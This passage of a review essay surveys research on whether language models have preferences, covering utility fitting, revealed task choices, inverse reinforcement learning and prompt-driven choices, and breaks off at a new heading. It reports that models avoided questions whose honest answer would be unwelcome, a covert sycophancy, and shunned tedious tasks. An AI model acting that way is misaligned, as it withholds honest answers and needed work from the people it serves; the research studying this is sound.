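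The utilities of more capable models were also more alike, and the researchers suspect this is because the models were trained on overlapping text. If so, the preferences would be less individual but still learned.

To test whether these utilities do more than summarise answers to a questionnaire, the researchers asked the models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers also trained a linear formula to predict utilities from a model's internal activity while it read about a single outcome. In larger models, the formula was nearly as accurate as fitting the utilities directly. This shows that information about an outcome's utility is present before the model compares it with another, but a model that merely knew how people rate the outcomes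 would carry the same information.

The best-known results of *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates. For each good, the researchers fitted a curve

*U*(*N*) = *a* × ln *N* + *b*

where *N* is the quantity, and then found the quantities at which two goods have equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. The method can turn a mild difference into a shocking one. If two goods share the same *a*, the exchange rate is *e* to the power of the difference in *b* divided by *a*. With a difference of 0.46, the rate is 1.6 to 1 when *a* is 1, but 10 to 1 when *a* is 0.2. A model that pays little attention to how many lives are at stake will therefore produce extreme rates even if it only slightly favours one country.

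### Valuing means and changing utilities

People value some things as a means to others. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models do the same, using 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two endings. In a scenario about promotion, for example, working hard might lead to promotion 70% of the time and not working hard 20% of the time. If being promoted is worth 1 and not being promoted 0, a model that values hard work only as a means should give the two starting situations utilities of 0.7 and 0.2. The researchers measured how far each model's utilities were from the best fit of this kind.

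The gap shrank as models became more capable, but it stayed large when the researchers replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, such as hard work making promotion less likely. The utilities therefore reflect how likely one outcome is to lead to another in reality. This doesn't show that the model values hard work for its results, since people who write about careers tend to praise both hard work and promotion. A more direct test would change how much a model values promotion, without including hard work in the training, and check whether its utility for hard work also changed.

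Mazeika and colleagues did change a model's utilities, but for a different purpose. They wanted Llama 3.1 8B to share the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly selected members of the public. They simulated the assembly by having a larger Llama model answer each question as six people with profiles drawn from US census data. They then trained the small model on 10,196 of these questions and tested it on another 2,550.

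The small model agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of test questions before training and 90.6% afterwards. The test pairs were new, so the model had not simply memorised answers. But the questions covered only 373 outcomes, and each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so the test mostly measures whether the model learned where familiar outcomes rank. The researchers also report that the model's political bias fell.

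In open-ended questions, the model chose its own highest-utility option 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% afterwards. The researchers interpret this as the model still using its utilities. It could also mean that, in a model this small, forced-choice utilities had little to do with its other answers even before training. Neither figure measures whether a model will work harder for an outcome it ranks highly.

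### Choosing a task and doing it

*AI Revealed Preferences*, by Wang and colleagues, comes from a different team than the stakes experiment. The researchers tested 20 models from ten providers under their rule that a model must do the task it picks. The model wrote "A" or "B" on the first line and then began the task. In the workplace tasks, the researchers cut the output off at 300 tokens to save money, but the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

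One experiment offered a model two versions of the same task, one always twice as long as the other. Three tasks were tedious, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals or sorting words alphabetically. The other three were creative, such as inventing metaphors or funny meanings for acronyms. The prompt contained only an instruction to pick a task and complete it, with no question about the model's preferences.

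A model might choose shorter lists because they are shorter, so the researchers compared tedious and creative jobs with outputs of the same length. For each job, they fitted a curve showing how often the model chose the shorter version as the lists grew, and took the curve's average height. They subtracted the average for creative jobs from the average for tedious ones. A model that chose only by length would score about zero. Most models scored above zero, and scores rose with capability. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the correlation between this score and a general intelligence index was 0.83. Among nine that don't reason, it was 0.58 (p = 0.10), which is weak evidence of a trend.

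In a second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the question-and-answer site Quora. The researchers had also asked each model for 20 pieces of writing, to see what it would produce without an assigned subject. Another model described 84% of the results as contemplative, and memory, attention and silence were common themes. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B write questions that might have prompted some of these pieces, and added 20 of these "leisure" questions to the set. They were the favourite category of nearly every model, ahead of explaining concepts and solving technical problems. Requests for product recommendations and ethical judgements ranked near the bottom.

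The researchers also had the models label a larger set of questions for features such as obscenity, and estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant.

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Change in the odds of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| A very helpful answer is possible | +204 | about 3 times higher |
| High risk of harm | −120 | about 2 times lower |
| Honest answer likely to be unwelcome | −310 | about 6 times lower |
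| Obscene | −463 | about 14 times lower |

All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids giving bad news by answering a different question. The effect was stronger when they used each model's own labels than when they used the majority's. They take this as support for the finding, though a model's label may partly reflect the same reluctance as its choice.

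More capable models again had stronger preferences, and on the Quora questions they had fewer cycles. On the workplace tasks, position bias may explain the trend in cycles. When the researchers left out the models with the strongest bias, the correlation between capability and cycles was only −0.25 (p = 0.42).

These choices are better evidence than answers about kayaks because the model has to do the work it chooses. In experiments with people, participants have a reason to choose honestly because they have to accept the option they pick. A model has the same incentive only if it already cares which task it does, which is what the experiment is meant to find out. Offering the same choices without requiring the work would show whether the requirement makes any difference.

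Developers have started to run similar tests themselves. For the 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report that accompanied the model, Anthropic had its models choose between two artificial tasks at a time, drawn from a set of 3,600. According to *Task Preferences*, an outside summary of the results, the best predictors of a model's choices were how helpful, harmless and difficult it judged the tasks to be. Mythos Preview's choices correlated more strongly with difficulty than those of any other model tested. It was also the first to show a statistically significant preference for tasks with more agency, meaning complex work that it could explore on its own.

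This fits the aversion to tedium in *AI Revealed Preferences*, although the two tests measured different things. Converting a long list of temperatures, for example, is tedious but not difficult.

### Whether training objectives explain the preferences

Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. AI companies sell models to people who want to hand over tedious work, so a model that avoids such work is bad for business. Developers also train models heavily on programming, yet the models would rather reflect on silence than fix a computer problem. The researchers conclude that AI systems have private preferences, much as individual people do.

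The argument shows that developers probably didn't intend these preferences. But training can produce tendencies that nobody intended, such as avoiding unwelcome truths. If people give lower ratings to answers that upset them, a model trained on those ratings may learn to avoid questions that lead to such answers. Wang and colleagues suggest much the same explanation. The preference conflicts with the aim of an honest and helpful assistant, but it may result directly from the ratings developers used to pursue that aim.

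Tedium aversion could have a similar origin. If a model gets each Roman numeral conversion right 99% of the time, it has a 45% chance of a perfect list of 80 and a 20% chance of a perfect list of 160. A model that has learned to favour tasks it can complete without a mistake would choose the shorter list of numerals. It would have no such reason to choose fewer metaphors, because a metaphor can't be wrong in the way a numeral can. The prompt also told models not to show any working, which makes mistakes more likely. The trend with capability counts somewhat against this explanation, because better models make fewer mistakes, though they may also be better at anticipating them. Testing models on tedious tasks they almost never get wrong, such as copying out a list, would help to separate an aversion to tedium from a tendency to avoid mistakes.

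The "leisure" result links what models write when nobody asks for anything in particular to what they choose when they have to pick, and a passing quirk of one prompt wouldn't produce that agreement. But the leisure questions are closer to ordinary work than the label suggests. The researchers' example asks what is so special about fungi, which any helpful assistant might expect to explain. Models also favoured ordinary requests to explain a concept, so they may choose leisure questions partly because these are safe, open and leave plenty to say.

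The unexplained dislike of real estate may reflect other features of the tasks. Each sector contributed only 20 tasks, which may have differed in length, clarity or the amount of calculation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that features correlated with their labels could be driving the choices. The models also agreed less about sectors than about types of question, with a median rank correlation between pairs of models of 0.53 for sectors and 0.79 for question types.

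These explanations all concern training after a model has learned to continue text. The preferences could also come from that first stage, since people often complain in writing about boring work and rarely about having to think of a metaphor. Wang and colleagues could not test this because they did not compare their models with base models, which have been through only the first stage. A partial comparison is possible because Meta and DeepSeek have published base versions of two of the study's 20 models, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3. The results would be hard to interpret, though, because a base model may continue the prompt with more questions instead of choosing one to answer.

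## The view that choices alone cannot identify preferences

A model that avoids long lists of Roman numerals may dislike tedium, or it may want a perfect answer and expect to make a mistake. Watching it turn down more lists won't show which, because both explanations predict the same choices. Sceptics argue that many combinations of goals, beliefs and ways of deciding could produce any pattern of behaviour. Machine learning researchers have proved several versions of this claim, often while trying to infer people's preferences from their behaviour, and the proofs also apply to AI systems. How much a researcher can learn from choices depends on what they assume about how the agent chooses.

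### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer the reward function from the agent's behaviour. The inferred function serves as a utility function. It is a hypothesis about what the agent is pursuing, and it may differ from the scores a grader gave the agent in training.

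Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that move between states by taking actions. An agent's policy determines which action it takes in each state. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1. Ng and Russell asked which reward functions make an observed policy optimal, meaning that no other policy would collect more discounted reward.

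One answer is always a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy then collects a total of zero, so every policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's general condition for a reward *R* that depends only on the state. A policy *π* is optimal if and only if, for every action *a*,

(*P*π − *P*a)(*I* − *γP*π)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0

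The term (*I* − *γP*π)⁻¹*R* gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy. *P*π and *P*a contain the probabilities of reaching each state next under the policy and under action *a*. The condition therefore means that switching to another action never leads to states that are worth more on average. If *R* is zero, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any policy in any environment, so further experiments can't rule out a zero reward.

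Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes a reward function that is zero everywhere, because all policies do equally well under it. But the rule chooses among reward functions that all fit the observed behaviour, so the behaviour is not evidence for the chosen one over the others.

### Two reward functions with the same behaviour

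Very different reward functions can lead to the same choices, even when none of them is zero everywhere. For example, suppose an agent can submit a report at once or write a plan first.

| Step | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Submit without a plan | 6 | 6 |
| Write a plan | 0 | 8 |
| Submit after planning | 10 | 2 |

Without discounting, both functions give 6 for submitting at once and 10 for planning first, so the agent plans first under either. The first function describes an agent that cares only about the finished report, while the second describes one that mostly enjoys planning.

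The second function comes from the first by potential-based shaping, a method that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, analysed. Programmers use shaping to speed up learning by rewarding progress towards a goal. They assign each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and add

*γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′. In the example, *γ* is 1, having a plan has a potential of 8 and every other state has a potential of 0. The agent gains 8 when it writes the plan and loses 8 when it submits, so the additions cancel.

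Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. They also proved that no other change to the rewards guarantees this, except multiplying them all by a positive number. Other changes may still preserve the optimal policy in a particular environment, so an observer who sees an agent in only one environment has even more candidate reward functions to consider.

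Watching the agent learn may not reveal its preferences either. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with the potentials added to its estimates of future reward. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and under a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. In the example, one learner gets 8 points for planning, while the other gets none but starts out expecting a plan to be worth 8 points.

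### Goals and decision procedures

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behaviour as the result of two parts, a reward function and a planner, which is a decision procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

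For a model that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, three of the possible pairs are:

| Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting | Decision procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Choose the highest reward |
| −1 | 0 | Choose the lowest reward |
| 0 | 0 | Cooperate, whatever the rewards |

The same construction works for any policy, because the observer can give a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does in each state and 0 to everything else. Every reward function fits every policy if the observer can freely choose the planner. For a language model, the procedure that ignores reward could be the trained network itself, which produces all of the model's choices, and this description includes no preferences.

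More data cannot separate these pairs, because they agree on what the agent would do in every possible situation, and Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows all of this behaviour. Held-out accuracy cannot separate them either. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted would predict the held-out choices just as well if their signs were reversed and the agent were modelled as minimising them.

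The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Drawing on an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever this person does, there is some reward function under which they lose at least half as much reward as the worst possible mistake would lose.

### What the simplicity argument proves

The natural reply is that an agent that carefully minimises the opposite of what it wants is needlessly complicated as a hypothesis. Scientists routinely reject such hypotheses in favour of the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this reply using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how complicated something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

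Their argument begins with the observation that running a fitting planner on its reward function produces the agent's policy, so a fitting pair can't be much simpler than the policy. But the three odd pairs above are only slightly more complex than the policy. Given a program for the policy, a programmer needs only a few extra lines to write "do this whatever the rewards", or to give a reward of 1 for doing it and add a procedure that picks the highest reward. These pairs are therefore close to the simplest that fit. Reversing the signs of both the reward function and the planner also takes only a few lines, so any sensible pair has a reversed counterpart of similar complexity.

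Both results hold for programming languages that can express these operations briefly, and "close" means within a constant that the researchers do not specify. That constant can matter a great deal because, under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit of program halves a hypothesis's probability. A difference of ten bits therefore makes one hypothesis about 1,000 times as likely as another. However, the proof gives no reason to expect the sensible pair to be the shorter one, and the difference may depend on the language.

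Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is considerably more complex than the odd ones. Their informal theorem includes this claim, but they later label it a conjecture. One of their reasons is that human biases have specific sizes. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a sensible account would have to include both effects. They add that people disagree about what counts as irrational, which suggests that a sensible account contains information the behaviour doesn't supply. These are reasonable arguments about people, but they don't establish how complex a sensible account of a language model would be. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a general preference for simplicity can't be relied on to find the sensible pair, but not that it would always choose a wrong one.

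Counting the time a program takes to run doesn't remove the problem, according to the paper's appendix. Requiring a simple reward function or a simple planner doesn't remove it either, because a reward of zero is as simple as a reward function can be, and "choose the highest reward" is a very simple planner. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what the agent is likely to want or what counts as deciding well. They argue that people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about each other's motives.

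### Assuming a model of error

Researchers who use the logistic choice rule already make an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, because the rule implies that mistakes are rarer when they lose more utility. When *β* is positive, the rule excludes a procedure that seeks the lowest utility. It also excludes a utility of zero for every outcome, unless the agent chooses at random. Choices between single outcomes then determine the utilities except for their zero point and scale.

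The assumption fails when an agent makes the same mistake every time. A model that prefers more points but reads 9.11 as larger than 9.9 will choose 9.11 points over 9.9 in nearly every trial, and a researcher using the rule will conclude that it prefers fewer points. Repeating the trial only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which Evans and colleagues build particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, into their model of the agent and estimate them together with its preferences. This helps if the agent has the biases the researchers thought of, but any bias they left out will still appear in the results as a preference.

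### Changing the environment

If we set aside an agent's mistakes, testing it in new environments can reveal a lot about its preferences. Amin and Singh imagine an experimenter who controls what every action leads to. The experimenter first offers choices between pairs of states to find the agent's favourite and least favourite, and assigns them rewards of 1 and 0. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability *α* and to the best state otherwise. If the agent is indifferent when *α* is 0.3, the state has a reward of 0.7.

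The experimenter can test many states at once, and each round of gambles halves the range of possible values. With 64 states, six rounds would find the best state, six more the worst, and another seven would determine the remaining rewards to within 1%. The method assumes that the agent always chooses optimally and that rewards depend only on the state. The scale and zero point of the rewards remain arbitrary. Zero reward for every state also still fits the choices, but only if an indifferent agent happened to choose as if it had preferences.

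Real experimenters have less control, so Amin and Singh also simulated an agent in a grid of 100 squares where the experimenter could only move the walls. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best method that used a single maze typically misjudged at least one square by more than 5 points. For example, an agent that always walks to the best square may pass through another on the way, and only a new maze can show whether it also values the second square. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) attributes the same limit, in its discussion of related work, to methods where a person and a machine act together in a single task.

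Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that choose partly at random, following a version of the logistic rule that takes future rewards into account. With 10 states and 3 actions in each, there are 30 unknown rewards. The observed probabilities of the three actions must add up to 1 in each state, so they supply only 20 independent numbers, which leaves one unknown per state. Cao and colleagues prove that the rewards *f* that fit a policy are exactly those of the form

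*f*(*s*, *a*) = *λ* log *π*(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − *γ*E[*v*(*s*′)]

where *π*(*a*|*s*) is the probability of action *a* in state *s*, E[*v*(*s*′)] is the expected value of the next state, and *λ* sets how random the choices are, like 1/*β*. The value *v* of each state can be any number at all. The agent's choices don't reveal how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from what it leads to.

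Observing a second policy can supply the missing information if the agent has the same rewards but discounts the future differently, or if its actions have sufficiently different consequences. In the planning example, if each step counts half as much as the one before, the agent that cares only about the report now gets 5 from planning first, so it submits at once for 6. The agent that enjoys planning gets 8 + 1 = 9 and still plans. Cao and colleagues prove that two such policies generally determine the rewards up to an added constant if the observer knows *λ*. But if the two environments are too similar, small errors in the measured probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

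Changing the consequences reveals the difference only if the rewards stay the same. Suppose the experimenter announces that every project will be cancelled after the planning stage. An agent that cares only about the report would submit at once, while one that gets 8 points from planning would still plan. But if the second agent also loses 8 points when a planned project is cancelled, it gains nothing from planning and also submits at once. Shaping can hide the difference again in this way whenever rewards may depend on the transition between states. Amin and Singh avoid this by tying rewards to states, and Cao and colleagues by tying them to actions in states.

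*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) emphasises that whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. Both reward functions predict that the agent will plan under the present rules, but their predictions differ for when it becomes less patient. Changing the environment cannot reveal whether an agent maximises *R* or minimises −*R*, because its behaviour would be the same in every environment.

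An experimenter can change the consequences of a language model's choice by rewriting the prompt, but the results apply only if the model has the same preferences under both versions. If the new wording changes what the model favours, the experimenter has in effect observed two agents with different preferences.

### Measuring beliefs separately

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to illustrate how beliefs and wants can be confused. Alice has three kings and two tens, and Bob can win only with four tens. Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards. She may want the money and infer from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens.

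Asking Alice how likely she thinks she is to win would separate these explanations. If she says 95%, she probably wants the money, and if she says 10%, she probably wants to lose. The same approach helps in the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier. If a model expects the other player to cooperate half the time, cooperating implies a weight of more than 0.3 on the other player's points.

This assumes that the stated belief is the one behind the choice, that asking doesn't alter it, and that the agent tries to get what it wants. Someone who reliably picks the worse option by her own standards could state a belief of 95%, call, and still want to lose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, knowing the belief gives only a lower limit on the weight, and even that requires the model to care about nothing except the two scores.

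Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at Alice's decision procedure. If she runs a program that estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they exceed 50%, she seems to want the money. But this assumes the program's variables mean what their names suggest, and a neural network's internal quantities have no names. Researchers can test their interpretations of these quantities on models they have trained to pursue a known goal.

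### Preferences as the best explanation

Some philosophers, called interpretationists, hold that having a preference just is being best explained as having it, so there is no hidden fact for the observer to miss. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, associate the view with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. A good interpretation balances simplicity against accuracy about what the system would do, including in situations that never arise. The view doesn't require consciousness or any particular mechanism, so even very simple creatures can have preferences.

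An interpretationist can quickly dismiss some of the rival explanations. On this view, if one ranking summarises thousands of a model's choices and predicts new ones, the model has the preferences in that ranking, even if its network never uses anything like a list of rewards. The procedure that ignores reward then describes the mechanism and is compatible with the preferences. Interpretationists also assume from the start that agents mostly act in ways that serve their goals, which excludes the agent that minimises −*R*. This is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, but interpretationists treat it as part of what "preference" means.

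Simplicity can also help choose between the two interpretations. To match the agent that cares only about its report, the agent that enjoys planning needs a bonus for planning and an exactly equal loss for cancellation. The interpretation that the agent cares only about its report is simpler and predicts the same behaviour.

Other rival explanations are harder to rule out. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that many philosophers who define beliefs and desires by the behaviour they produce can't define either without the other, so an interpreter has to assign both at once. The same choice can then fit a different desire if the belief is also different, as in Alice's case. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, observes that people answer questions for reasons, such as wanting to tell someone something, and asks whether language models do too. A wish to help the user would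 explain many of a model's answers, but so would a wish for high marks from graders who reward help, and neither explanation is obviously simpler.

An experimenter could separate these two interpretations by finding cases where graders reward an unhelpful answer. But a model might help in some of these cases and please the grader in others. Each interpretation would then need exceptions, and interpretationists have not agreed on how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. They can accept that there is sometimes no fact about which interpretation is right, and that a model has a preference only where the good interpretations agree. A researcher could then say that a model avoids long lists of numerals, but might have no basis for saying that it dislikes tedium.

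Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act. They use research on the inner workings of language models to argue that such a model meets key conditions for having representations. This kind of evidence could help researchers choose between interpretations that fit the behaviour equally well, though a strict interpretationist would not require it.

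Interpretationism also gives no special status to preferences that come from training. *AI Wellbeing* discusses language agents, programs that combine a language model with a written memory, and suggests that the best candidate for a desire in such an agent is a sentence in its memory beginning "You desire that". An experimenter could write such a sentence about earning points. If wanting points then best explains what the agent does, an interpretationist can say that the agent wants points, at least while the sentence remains in its memory. To attribute the preference to training, a researcher would have to find it across many prompts that don't supply it.

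## The view that measured preferences come from the prompt

Finding a preference across many prompts is difficult because every prompt influences the model's choice. Some researchers think the prompt determines that choice almost entirely. On their view, a model that picks one option over another may be reacting to a phrase, playing a character that suits the conversation, or imitating people described in its training data. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted would then describe the answers to one way of asking, and would change if the questions were asked differently.

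### A model that plays many characters

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a language model as a simulator that can play an unlimited number of characters. At any point in a conversation, the model keeps a distribution over all the characters that could have produced the text so far, and each new word narrows it. Shanahan and colleagues think the idea of role-play lets people keep using words like "belief" and "desire" to explain a chatbot's behaviour without mistaking it for a human. They concede that the comparison with an actor is imperfect, because a model plays many parts at once.

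If this view is right, choice frequencies are easy to misread. Under the logistic choice rule, a model that picks A over B in 70% of trials has a moderate preference for A. But the same figure would appear if 70% of the characters always picked A and the rest always picked B, in which case none of them would have a moderate preference.

A mixture of characters can produce cyclic preferences that no single character has. Suppose a model plays three characters equally often. The first ranks three outcomes A, B, C from best to worst, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the model makes each of these choices two-thirds of the time. No utility function fits this pattern, although each character's choices fit a utility function of their own.

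Developers train models to answer as a helpful assistant, which narrows the range of characters the models play. The role-play account is therefore compatible with a chatbot that answers most questions consistently, but it predicts that the answers will change when something in the prompt makes a different character more likely.

### Improving one of the options

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether a model's preferences stay consistent after a small change to the options. If a model prefers A to B, and A+ has more of whatever makes A good, the model should also prefer A+ to B. A model that picks A+ over A, A over B, and B over A+ has cyclic preferences.

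The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a ladder of seven tiers. MINT's *Incoherent Values?*, slides from the researchers' laboratory, shows the ladder for "A human is happy for ten minutes." The person feels a faint flicker of contentment in the bottom tier and more intense happiness than ever before in the top tier. After GPT-5.5 checked the order of the tiers, the researchers kept 100 of their 146 ladders. They compared every tier with 30 fixed statements, using 20 trials for each pair and reversing the order of the options in half of them. For each ladder and statement, this gives a curve of seven win rates, which should never fall as the tiers improve.

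| Curves that never fall | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

The average across all 16 model versions was 59.5%. The models could distinguish better tiers from worse ones, since they chose the higher tier 97.3% of the time when both came from the same ladder. Reasoning helped most models, though not GLM-4.5. Size did not reliably predict performance, as GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4.

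A good utility fit can hide such failures. Suppose a model picks the fixed statement over tiers 1, 2, 3 and 5, but picks tiers 4, 6 and 7 over the statement. A utility function that places the statement between tiers 3 and 4 predicts six of the seven choices. If the model also ranks the tiers correctly among themselves, only one of the 56 possible triples among these eight outcomes is a cycle, or 1.8%. The curve fails even though both figures are good. Ajayi and colleagues also found good fits alongside failed curves. They fitted a formula to 80% of the comparisons, using the tier and the fixed statement to predict each choice. They tested it on the rest by pairing trials in which the model chose the ladder option with trials in which it didn't. The formula gave the first trial in a pair the higher probability of that choice 91.8% of the time on average. With the tiers shuffled, this fell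 to 66.4%.

The strict test can exaggerate the incoherence, because one dip anywhere in a curve counts as a failure. The researchers also set the models to give their most likely answer every time, so repeated trials were nearly identical. When two options are nearly equal, a slight effect of wording can therefore flip a whole set of answers. On average, the best-fitting curve that moved in only one direction explained 93% of the variation in win rates, so most failures were probably local dips.

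The test can also be too lenient, since a flat curve passes. A model that ignored the tiers and always chose the fixed statement would get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its curves were also flat. With reasoning on, only 58% of them showed a statistically significant trend, the lowest share of any version.

In one of MINT's examples, GLM-4.5 became less likely to choose a human's happiness over saving an alligator's life when the happiness rose from tier 3 to tier 4, and again from tier 6 to tier 7. Tier 4 is the original seven-word sentence, while tiers 3 and 5 each have more than twenty words. The model may have favoured the fuller description. If so, the result would support the view that wording drives choices, but it would not show that the model has inconsistent values about happiness.

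MINT argues that the results support the role-play account, because the base version of GLM-4.5, which has had no training as an assistant, passed only 10.1% of the time. But a fixed mixture of characters can't explain the failures. If every character prefers more happiness to less, each one switches from the alligator to the human at most once as the tiers rise, so the average rate of choosing the human never falls. The role-play account must also assume that the wording of an option changes which character answers. The test may also have been harder for the base model, because the researchers scored it by the probabilities it gave to each answer, which can dip by tiny amounts, whereas the other models mostly gave the same answer every time.

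Ajayi and colleagues also found more failures on religion and personal freedom than on saving lives. They suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. This explanation is plausible, but only one of the 100 ladders concerned religion and only three concerned personal freedom.

### Preferences between invented currencies

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, studied a preference that models can't have had before the test. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B that the two were worth exactly the same. They then told the models that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas, and so on. The models chose between a lottery, with equal chances of 10 Tenits and 10 Tanas, and a certain payment in one of the currencies. The lottery always pays 10 units, so a model that values the currencies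 equally has no reason to accept a certain payment of less than 10.

When the certain payment was 10 units, 37.5% of the runs followed the reported preference, taking the payment in the currency people liked but not in the other. When the payment was 5 units, 17% still did, although this cost half the money. Yechiam and Tarabeih reversed the currencies in half of the runs, so a liking for the word "Tenits" can't explain the result.

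In another version, the reported choices gave no evidence of which currency people liked. People preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas and 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, as would anyone who valued the two equally. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o always inferred in its written answers that people did too. Both versions reported human choices, so the experiment doesn't show what the models would do without such a report. It does isolate the effect of which currency people were reported to choose, because the models' preference reversed when the report did.

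Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that the models copy human behaviour without working out what it reveals. The prompt makes the models' inference more reasonable than that conclusion implies. It began with the statement that people "tend to treat them differently", followed by four examples in which people took Tenits. A human reader might also conclude that people like Tenits, since the examples would otherwise have no point.

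The researchers found similar copying of loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. They gave GPT-4o the summary of a paper estimating that people weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains, and its choices then implied a weight of 1.79. The weight was 1.04 with a paper that estimated 1.07, and 1.09 with no paper. These prompts told the model to use only the information provided, which amounts to telling it to copy. Another experiment, without that instruction, is more persuasive. In it, both models imitated the results of a fictitious study with 43 participants about as closely as those of one with 10,583.

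The preference for Tenits came from the prompt, but the tendency to value what people value must have come from training, because nobody told the models to do that. A researcher who measured only the models' choices could easily report the preference and miss the tendency behind it.

### Estimating a dislike of inequality

Concern for fairness is a better candidate for a learned preference, since people often write about it. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) measured this concern in ten models with a version of the dictator game. One player offers the other a share *p* of a pot of money and keeps the rest. If the other player refuses, the first player keeps everything, so a player who wants only money offers nothing.

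The researchers used a utility function from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

*v*(*p*) = (1 − *p*) − *α* × max(1 − 2*p*, 0) − *β* × max(2*p* − 1, 0)

The first term is the share the player keeps. Here *α* measures how much the player dislikes having more than the other person, and *β* how much they dislike having less. If *α* is 0.42, about the average in studies of people, keeping the whole pot is worth 1 − 0.42 = 0.58 and an equal split is worth 0.5, so the player keeps everything. If *α* is 1.5, keeping everything is worth −0.5, so the player prefers an equal split. Utility changes at a constant rate between these two offers, so the best offer is nothing when *α* is below 0.5 and half when it is above. Under this formula, an offer of 30% can only be random variation, which Cook and colleagues included by extending the logistic choice rule to many possible offers.

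For eight of the models, the researchers estimated *α* at between about 1.5 and 3.7, which implies a much stronger dislike of being ahead than people usually show. Their estimate for Llama 4 Maverick was only 0.17. Gemma 3 offered nothing every time, so its offers had no variation from which to estimate its preferences. The size of the pot barely affected the models' offers, which the researchers take as a sign that the preferences are consistent.

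Some of the generosity may not come from a concern for fairness. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, justified offering 40% by saying that people commonly accept offers of around 40–50%. That would be a good reason in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but in this game the first player loses nothing from a refusal. Phi 4 seems to have recalled research on the better-known game, and the formula counts the resulting offer as a dislike of inequality.

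### Changing the description or the character

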